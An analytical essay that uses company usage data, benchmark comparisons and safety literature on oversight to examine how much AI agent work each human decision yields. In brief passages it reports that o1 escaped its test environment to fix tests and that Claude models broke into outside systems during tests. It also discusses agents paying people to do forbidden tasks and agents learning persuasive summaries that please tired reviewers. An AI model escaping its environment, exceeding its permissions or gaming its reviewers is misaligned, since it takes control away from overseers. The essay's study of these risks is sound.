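Anthropic timed each turn, which starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed over several months. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. One turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, so someone who gives Claude 50 instructions a day would see one about every four working weeks.

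The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that model ability wasn't the only cause, and that models could have handled more independence than people gave them. But the mix of users was also changing. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, while the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Newcomers give Claude less freedom, so the median could stay flat even if every experienced user delegated more each month. Turn length also depends on model speed, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

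Agents that companies use in their own operations also tend to stop after a few steps. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Anthropic cites the same survey as evidence that such agents are usually simple and supervised. Designers may have limited the steps out of caution or because the model was too weak to do more, so the survey is better evidence of how much work companies delegate than of how much they could delegate.

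### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Switching raises work per decision even when the agent does the same work. If an instruction leads to ten actions and the user approves each one, the task takes 11 decisions, counting the instruction and the approvals. With automatic approval it takes one, so work per decision rises elevenfold, but the user saves perhaps a minute if each approval would have been a quick click.

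Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble rather than approving every step. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction from anyone. Either way, they step in about once every 11 turns, far less often than once per action.

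Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and 12% to request a password or some other access. Users could have supplied the access in advance, but many of the choices probably appeared only once the work was under way. Users interrupted most often to add technical context or correct something, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements.

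So the time people spend answering questions isn't fixed per task. Because Anthropic sorted tasks by complexity rather than hours of work, its data don't show whether the number of questions grows in proportion to task length or more slowly.

On customers' own systems, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, though less human involvement in complex tasks seems backwards for safety. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude also judged that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but longer runs are more likely to include one. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

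As the tool improved from August to December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and their success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the sessions contained as much work as before, work per intervention rose by about 64%. Multiplying this by the doubled success rate to get a threefold gain would be wrong, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions are averaged over all sessions.

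### What one instruction sets off

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four instructions. Each instruction led on average to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output.

An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when the user kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning as well. That is roughly double the activity per instruction, a modest gain for handing over the more important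 choices.

The user's knowledge of the subject made a similar difference. Sessions by experts averaged 12 actions and 3,200 words per instruction, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of that gap comes from experts doing different work. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found that each step up its five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. That compounds to 41% more actions and 63% more output from the bottom of the scale to the top.

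Expertise also improved the success rate, with most of the gain between the novice and intermediate levels. By the strictest measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written in 19% of cases, and everyone else in 5% to 7%. A company that wants more from each instruction may therefore gain more by choosing who gives it than by making the task longer.

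The study leaves out runs that no user was steering interactively, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. These likely include many of the longest runs, so machine work per human decision could be higher across all use than in the sessions studied.

### Requests for a day's work

In *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI estimated how long requests to its coding agent, Codex, would have taken a person. In May 2026, 80.6% of a sample of individual users made at least one request for more than half an hour of human work, 70.2% made one for more than an hour, and 25.6% made one for more than eight hours. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, the research paper behind these figures, that the eight-hour share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

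These are shares of users rather than requests, so someone who sends 200 small requests and one for a day's work counts the same as someone who delegates a day's work every morning. The estimates also come from an AI model reading the transcripts, and they describe what people asked for, whether or not they could use the results. Many more people are clearly trying long tasks, but it's much less clear how much of their accepted work comes from those tasks.

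People were also running more agents at once. More than 10% of users managed at least three at once at some point each week. By June 2026, the top 1% of daily users inside OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That requires running at least three agents at once for part of the day, since two running nonstop would produce only 48 hours. Total running time can therefore grow because people run more agents, as well as because tasks get longer.

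Academic scientists have supervised the work more closely. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when it needed more expertise. These were mostly conversations, and reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use, but harder work needed more human input along the way, as it did with Claude Code.

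### Inside OpenAI's research organisation

The most detailed figures on heavy use come from OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the organisation's agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October.

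An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the total includes every agent running in parallel and any agents they start. So 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Running time doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did.

Use is also very uneven. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest use cost up to $23,000 a day, so an average of 5.7 agent-workdays may be a poor guide to how much work a typical researcher manages to direct.

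OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring useful work. An AI classifier estimated how long each delegated task would have taken a person and whether the agent finished it without a person stepping in.

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some tasks that don't succeed unassisted still succeed with help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of these tasks that succeeded unassisted were less than half of all successes, so more than 70% succeeded overall.

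Stepping in to help an agent can be a good use of a person's time. Suppose a six-hour task takes 30 minutes of human time if the agent succeeds alone, an hour if it succeeds with help, and 30 minutes if it fails and the person drops it. If 35% of tasks succeed alone, 35% succeed with help and 30% fail, the person gets 6.2 hours of accepted work per human hour. If the person never stepped in and dropped every task the agent couldn't finish alone, they would get 4.2. The minutes are invented, but the example shows why a tool that makes correction easy can be more useful than a longer unattended run.

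The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Doubling a task's length, from the first band in the table to the second, lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points in October.

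The improvement since March is hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose a team divides its requests equally between tasks with a 79% success rate and tasks with a 25% success rate. Its average is 52%. If the team learns from experience and delegates four of the easier tasks for every harder one, the average rises to 68% with the same agents. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Choosing tasks better helps the person delegating, but it doesn't make the agent more capable.

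### Where the researchers' time went

Agents seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. The number of posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and the posts apparently didn't move to another channel run by people. Getting help from agents saved time for both the researcher with the problem and the colleague who would have answered.

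People still choose what to work on. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output between January and August, even though agents did more of every kind of research activity. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped with important ideas for its successor.

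OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on whatever is hardest to automate, which follows from Amdahl's law. Some of the hours saved on troubleshooting therefore go into reading the output of several agents at once rather than into extra research. In its mathematical work, for example, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others the same day.

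OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. Answers about a hypothetical trade like this are hard to interpret. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and people's poor calibration on such questions.

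### Real tasks and benchmark horizons

OpenAI's researchers get much shorter reliable runs from agents than benchmark results suggest. Naam compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons derived from benchmark scores. At 80% success and for comparable models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the benchmark estimate of the 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes.

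A rough calculation from the success rates in the table gives a similar answer. It uses the geometric midpoint of each band, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fits the two curves discussed earlier, the Weibull and METR's logistic.

| | March, Weibull | March, logistic | October, Weibull | October, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 35 min | 51 min | 2 h 11 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 3 min | 13 min | 10 min | 16 min |

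Each curve has only two points, and all the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But the 50% horizons for October are close to the lengths of the measured tasks, and they are about a twentieth of the one-working-week horizon that METR's latest benchmark results suggest.

The gap is smaller at 50% than at 80% because success on real tasks falls slowly as tasks get longer. Large differences in difficulty between tasks of similar length could explain this slow decline, as with METR's benchmark tasks.

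Naam also argues, from OpenAI's 80% success figures for June to October, that real horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark trends predict. The table supports this claim less well. At 50% success, the horizon doubled every four to five months between March and October, not far from METR's recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. At 80%, it either tripled or grew by less than a third, depending on the curve fitted. I think the difference in level is reliable only to an order of magnitude, and the difference in growth could come mostly from the choice of curve.

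In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections from critics. One is that the benchmark side of the comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, rather than METR's own tests. This objection matters less than it might, because if GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, the curves fitted earlier put its 80% horizon between 6 and 14.5 hours, still 30 to 70 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

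Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Anthropic's published studies can't settle this because they don't report success by task length. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less data than OpenAI.

The third objection is that some real requests are impossible, which could explain a large part of the gap. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that no longer exists, or for a fix to something that isn't broken. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That makes the 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter if the failure rate is constant, and nearly nine times shorter under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. But an impossible request still takes up the delegating person's time, so the shorter horizon is the relevant one for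 planning a week's work.

Naam's comparison also weakens Anthropic's conclusion that models could handle more independence than people allow. If reluctance were the main reason for short runs, long tasks should usually have succeeded when people did delegate them. OpenAI's researchers had strong incentives to delegate long tasks, but about two-thirds of their four-to-eight-hour tasks didn't succeed without help. Some users may be too cautious, but much of the difference between benchmarks and practice seems to come from the tasks themselves.

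### Whether more machine work became more progress

More agent activity can accompany faster research without causing it. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing supply had also grown a lot. METR (2026) points out that estimating AI's share of progress requires separate estimates of how much human research and training compute contributed. These estimates also come late, because the gains can be seen only after a model has them.

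Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to the end of October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

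Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR says this drop may have occurred because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

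*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors were probably more important in late 2025. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI multiplies that rate by 1.6.

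Amdahl's law gives a rough check on that number. To make a whole job 1.6 times faster, AI has to speed up at least 38% of the original work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Even if that 26% had taken no time, the whole job would have gone only 1.35 times faster. So if both estimates are about right, a large part of the gain came from work that people still led, with AI helping in smaller pieces. Research isn't a fixed job, and benchmark scores don't have to rise in step with it, but the comparison suggests that long delegated tasks were not the main source of the acceleration.

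The measured progress is also on well-specified tasks, where delegation works best. It may be slower on work with unclear goals, which requires more human judgement.

If the need for human direction were already slowing research, we would expect to see signs of it at a company that uses agents this heavily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how close Anthropic's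 researchers are to the limit of what they can direct.

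## Whether longer delegation is a form of autonomy

A company that tells an agent to replace its billing system, instead of giving it forty smaller instructions, still sets the goal and accepts or rejects the result. But the agent now makes the choices that the smaller instructions would have settled. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system makes consequential choices without a person deciding or reviewing them. Drexler proposed services under human direction partly to keep autonomy low. If longer tasks get more work from each human decision by raising autonomy, they give up some of the safety that made such services attractive.

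### The case against longer tasks

The objection gets stronger as tasks grow, because the agent's choices change in kind as well as in number. An agent told to correct a rounding error chooses which lines of code to change. An agent told to replace the billing system also chooses what to build first and what each part must achieve. An agent told to reduce late payments may decide whether the billing system is the problem or whether customers need different credit terms. In all three cases the person makes two decisions, one to set the task and one to accept the result, but in the third the agent also sets goals that a manager would normally set.

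Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that AIs are pushed towards autonomy because it makes them more capable as well as faster. The essay compares tools, which only answer questions, with agents, which act. An agent can do whatever a tool can, by choosing not to act, and it does better wherever acting helps, for example by running an experiment, fetching a missing fact or deciding how long to think. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

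If Gwern is right, an AI system that leaves its choices to people will be both slower and worse at long tasks. But the argument assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. An agent with better results on average can also make mistakes that are rarer but worse, so a company might still prefer a tool for handling its customers' money. Gwern expects such worries to slow the move to agents without removing the pressure to make it.

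Some safety researchers argue that long, open-ended tasks also require something very like wanting. Over a week of work, files turn out to be missing, services go down and plans fail in ways that no instruction covered. To finish anyway, a system has to keep working towards the same result by whatever route is open, which looks the same from the outside as having a goal. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their engineers want. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

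Some indirect evidence links these traits to success on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that an agent needs persistence, dexterity and adaptability before it can do long tasks reliably. Scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench. The results are preliminary, and the correlation may reflect only general ability, since stronger models do better on almost every test.

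Persisting with an assigned goal is different from having goals that outlast the assignment. A model can work around ten obstacles to finish a billing system and then have no remaining goal that requires the company's servers. Success on week-long tasks is weak evidence of lasting goals, which Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services will be superhuman in many ways before any single AI is, but thought Drexler's framework might fit less well once AI becomes truly dangerous.

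But persistence within a task can do harm by itself. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had pursued test tasks so recklessly that they discounted evidence that outside systems were real and broke into them.

### Duration and discretion

One reply to the objection is that a task's length is separate from how much freedom it gives the system. *Discretion* is the range of choices a system may make for itself during a task. These four invented tasks differ in discretion, running time, the system's permissions, and whether people can undo the result.

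| Task | Running time | Discretion | Permissions | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate a bridge design in 10,000 storms | A week | Almost none, because engineers fixed the model and the inputs | Read the design, write to one folder | Yes, by deleting the folder |
| Reject one of two job applicants by email | A minute | Large | Send email for the company | Hardly |
| Rebuild the billing system on an isolated copy | 3 h 20 min | Large | Change the copy | Yes, until the company starts using it |
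| Delete customer records older than seven years | A minute | Almost none | Delete live records | Only from a backup |

The length of a task is a poor measure of its autonomy or danger. The simulation runs longest and involves the least autonomy. The rejection takes a minute but decides something that may matter to two people for years. The deletion involves little autonomy but could do the most damage if someone typed the wrong number of years.

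However, neither the simulation nor the deletion needs an AI agent, since ordinary software has done such jobs for decades. Companies pay for agents because agents can make choices that their instructions leave open. In such work, discretion usually does grow with length. At the earlier rate of 20 unsettled choices per hour, a 40-hour task contains 800. Most of them may be trivial, such as what to name a file, but a longer task is more likely to include one that isn't.

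How much autonomy a company gives up also depends on where the saved time comes from. In the earlier example, each task took 15 minutes of human time plus 5 minutes for each hour of machine work. Forty one-hour tasks then take 13 hours 20 minutes of human time, and one 40-hour task takes 3 hours 35 minutes. If the 5 minutes go on questions and review, the person spends 200 minutes on those either way, and the whole saving comes from spending the fixed 15 minutes once instead of 40 times.

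The agent gains discretion over what to do next if the person used to spend the 15 minutes deciding that, but not if they spent them opening files and getting back into the project. In this example, the agent can do more than 12 hours of work per human hour only if the person also gives less attention to each hour of work, which means that some choices no longer get any human attention.

Permission can also last much longer than a task. Zhu and Cai describe agents along three independent dimensions rather than ranking them on a single scale of autonomy. The dimensions are what an agent has authority to change, how long its goals, memory and permissions last, and how directly it affects the world. They also distinguish lasting memory from lasting authority. An agent that still has last month's password is a greater risk than one that only remembers last month's work, because it can still act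 on policies that may have changed.

One human decision can set a one-minute job to run every night for a year. Each run adds to the work done from that decision, though the task itself stays short. For such jobs, Zhu and Cai recommend budgets, audit records, conditions for renewing permission and a way to withdraw it.

### Fixed bounds on an open task

Drexler answers that a service can do a large task within limits that people set on its purpose, its scope of action, its resources and the side effects it may cause. He also addresses a standard worry about advanced AI, that a system with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because those help with most goals. He replies that this applies to goals about the long-term future. A system that has to translate one book by Friday gains nothing from running after that. Any effort it spent on staying in operation would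 be wasted, and developers can train systems not to waste effort.

A narrow purpose isn't enough by itself. Drexler credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the example of a system told to play the best possible game of chess, which could serve that goal by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The limits on time, resources and scope have to prevent this, and people can set them without fully describing the task. A company can give an agent a $200 budget, a Friday deadline and access to nothing but a copy of the billing system, even if the company has only a rough idea of what the new system should do.

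A budget doesn't fully limit an agent either, because an agent that can spend money can pay people to do what it isn't permitted to do. Zhu and Cai describe an online marketplace where agents can post jobs for people and release payment. In a study of 303 postings there, the researchers traced 99 to channels meant for software. They also found postings for impersonation and getting around login checks.

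Limits on side effects are the hardest to set in advance. Suppose the billing agent discovers that the old system gives 30 customers a discount that isn't in any contract. Removing it might correct a mistake or break a promise that a salesperson made years ago. The agent can keep or remove the discount within its budget, by Friday and on the copy, so none of those limits determines which it should do.

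Drexler has two answers to this kind of gap. First, people can get what they want without formally specifying it. Translation systems learn from examples, so they work well although nobody can define a good translation. Second, a system can ask. Drexler expects predictions of what people would *approve* to be less reliable than predictions of what would *concern* them, so the system should ask when it predicts concern and is unsure of approval. The discount fits this rule well, since a new developer on the project would probably ask about it too.

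Asking takes human time, however, and the agent has to notice which choices matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person would want to make 16 of the 800 choices in the 40-hour task. The agent asks about 12 of them and about 12 trivial ones, and each interruption takes six minutes. The questions add 2 hours 24 minutes, which lowers the work per human hour from 11.2 to 6.7, and the agent still makes four important choices alone. An agent that asks less often saves time but makes more of the important choices itself, as the aquarium agent did when it never asked where the family lived.

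Drexler relies on dividing up the largest tasks. In response to a warning from the safety literature that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, he argues that no developer would treat cancer research as one task. Separate systems would design experiments, analyse data and compare proposals, while people would oversee investments, experiments on living subjects and patient treatment, as laws and institutional rules already require.

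Dividing the work among separate AI services makes each service safer, but whatever coordinates them now has the discretion that people were worried about. If a person coordinates them, the tasks are short again and the person's time limits the work. If another AI system does, that system decides what to work on next. Drexler includes project management among the tasks that AI could take over.

People would then have to keep the strategic decisions, and Drexler argues that they can do so without falling behind. An AI that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options, and strategy rarely needs an answer within seconds. Missile defence does, but a government can decide in advance when to use it. The difficulty in ordinary projects is telling strategic decisions from technical ones. In hour 2 of the billing project, whether to store amounts in dollars looked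 like a technical detail, but by hour 30 German customers were getting the wrong invoices because of that choice.

### Scales of autonomy

Most scales of autonomy leave out the length of the task. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 of 10, a person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. Higher up, it reports only when asked or when it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person. The drone software that fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds was at level 6.

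This scale applies to one decision at a time, so the level of a long task depends on what counts as the decision. If a company reviews a finished billing system before using it, the agent is at level 5 for the system as a whole. But the agent makes most of the project's 800 choices at level 7 or 8, because it acts first and people find out later or not at all. Doubling the length of the task leaves these levels the same but doubles the number of choices made at level 7 or 8.

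In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level. An agent could spend a week collecting and analysing sales data and leave the choice of new prices to a manager. Under this scheme, a person can keep close control of a long task if the long part comes before the decision. But the agent's analysis can narrow the choice, for example by leaving out a price the manager would have preferred.

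In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed grading agents by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The length of a task affects the grade only if it changes that role. For example, a user who answers an agent's questions every day for a month is still a consultant, and one who only watches a ten-minute run and can switch it off is an observer.

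*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's impact and oversight from its code, without running it. Impact covers the actions the agent can take and the environment it can reach. Oversight covers whether it consults a person, whether anyone can see what it is doing, and whether its steps are fixed, limited in number or unlimited. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Eight of the ten could run any code they wrote, and seven got the highest autonomy score for how rarely they consulted a person.

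A longer task raises this score only if the developer removes a limit or an approval to allow it. An agent limited to ten steps and one limited to 10,000 both count as limited. The researchers agreed fairly well overall (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement on which actions an agent could take was only 0.30. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval, a detail their scale doesn't capture.

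Some researchers do grade autonomy by how long a task would take people, from minutes to months. Longer tasks then require more autonomy by definition, but task length is better described as a measure of ability. The definition in 2005 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also counts against Drexler. NIST calls a system fully autonomous if people expect it to accomplish its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". A bounded service that finishes its task without help meets that definition, however tightly people have limited it.

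### Whether people can take the work back

Giving an agent more discretion is less serious if people can reverse the decision later. They can usually cancel a run and withdraw permissions within minutes, but doing the work without the agent is much harder, and it gets harder the more a company gains from longer delegation. In the first example of the throughput cap, a person with 40 hours a week supplied 10% of the total time and directed 360 hours of machine work. Doing that work by hand would take nine more full-time people. When the human share fell to 2%, the machine work rose to 1,960 hours, which would take 49 people.

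People may also lose the skills they would need. Gwern compares overseers to drivers who follow satellite navigation and no longer know the way. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, players increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes as simple as clicking on the wrong square. A person who can still overrule the machine may then do more harm than good by doing so.

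Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents is already making people less able to oversee them. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, yet has to step in when something unusual happens.

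The paper is a review with no new experiment, and its evidence is uneven. The most relevant evidence comes from experienced developers who oversee coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Other studies found that people think less critically when they rely on AI, and that experts trust it too much in areas just outside their own field. The paper also cites early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a very different task from reviewing a week of programming.

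These findings mix lapses of attention with loss of skill. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but a programmer who hasn't written billing code for two years won't. Both would miss errors in a test, so researchers can't distinguish the two causes by counting missed errors alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies for both, including breaks and job rotation for fatigue and regular work without AI to maintain skill.

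The evidence also doesn't show whether longer tasks make matters worse. People who have to approve many small actions stop reading them closely, and longer tasks could reduce that problem by requiring fewer approvals. Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work before asking for review. But people who see only finished work get less practice doing the work and know less about how the agent reached its result. Longer delegation could make overseers more attentive but less skilled, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

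The more machine work a company gets from each human hour, the more it gives up when employees take time to keep up their skills. Suppose a programmer spends four hours a week working without AI. With one-hour tasks, which yield 3 hours of machine work per human hour, the company gives up 12 hours of machine work a week. With 40-hour tasks, which yield 11.2, it gives up about 45. A company that delegates longer tasks therefore has a stronger reason to skip the practice, even though it also has more to lose if its overseers are unskilled.

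One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. Anthropic's usage data give the objection some support, since experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. This suggests that they had changed how they oversee the agent, but it doesn't show whether they caught the errors that mattered.

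Mitchell and colleagues also predict a feedback loop that could make oversight worse over time, though they don't report a case of it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Drexler saw a similar danger in AI advice. He wanted developers to train advisers to give advice that works if people follow it, without rewarding the advisers when people do, but he expected competition to favour persuasive advice anyway.

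### Relaxing approvals as a system proves reliable

Guidance on AI agents now commonly recommends relaxing approvals only as an agent demonstrates reliability, and keeping them strictest for risky or irreversible actions. Zhu and Cai's version, which they call justified delegation, requires more than a good success rate. Before widening what an agent may do, people need evidence that its authority has limits, that they can trace its actions, that they will detect failures and recover from them safely, and that human control works. Zhu and Cai offer this as a rule of thumb, not a passing score.

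An agent's measured reliability depends on how many of its errors reviewers catch. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 5% of tasks and its reviewer catches 80% of them. The record shows errors in 4% of tasks. If the reviewer becomes careless and catches only 40%, the record shows 2%, and the agent seems twice as reliable as before. A company that relaxed approvals on that evidence would be giving the agent more freedom because its reviewer had become less careful.

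Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers find them. This separates the reviewer's performance from the agent's, but a precise estimate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 56% to 94%. Someone who reviews one large project a week, with one planted error in each, would need 20 weeks to get an estimate this rough.

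Testing the agent takes longer still. As in Lijo's example, confirming an error rate below 1% takes about 300 consecutive error-free results, which is practical for short tasks but not for week-long ones. The company may well switch to a newer model before the record is complete, and the new model would need its own record. Success on short tasks can't substitute for success on long ones, because Zhao's experiments suggest that even the first part of a long task can be harder than the same work done as a separate task.

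Companies can build up evidence faster for particular actions than for whole tasks. A business that sends 300 invoices a day could have staff check one day's invoices before they go out. If all 300 are correct and cover every kind of customer and currency, the business has good grounds for letting the agent send similar invoices without approval, whether the task lasts an hour or a month. Some actions, such as deleting an old database, happen only once a year. The agent will never have a long enough record to take these without approval, but one approval a year takes almost no time.
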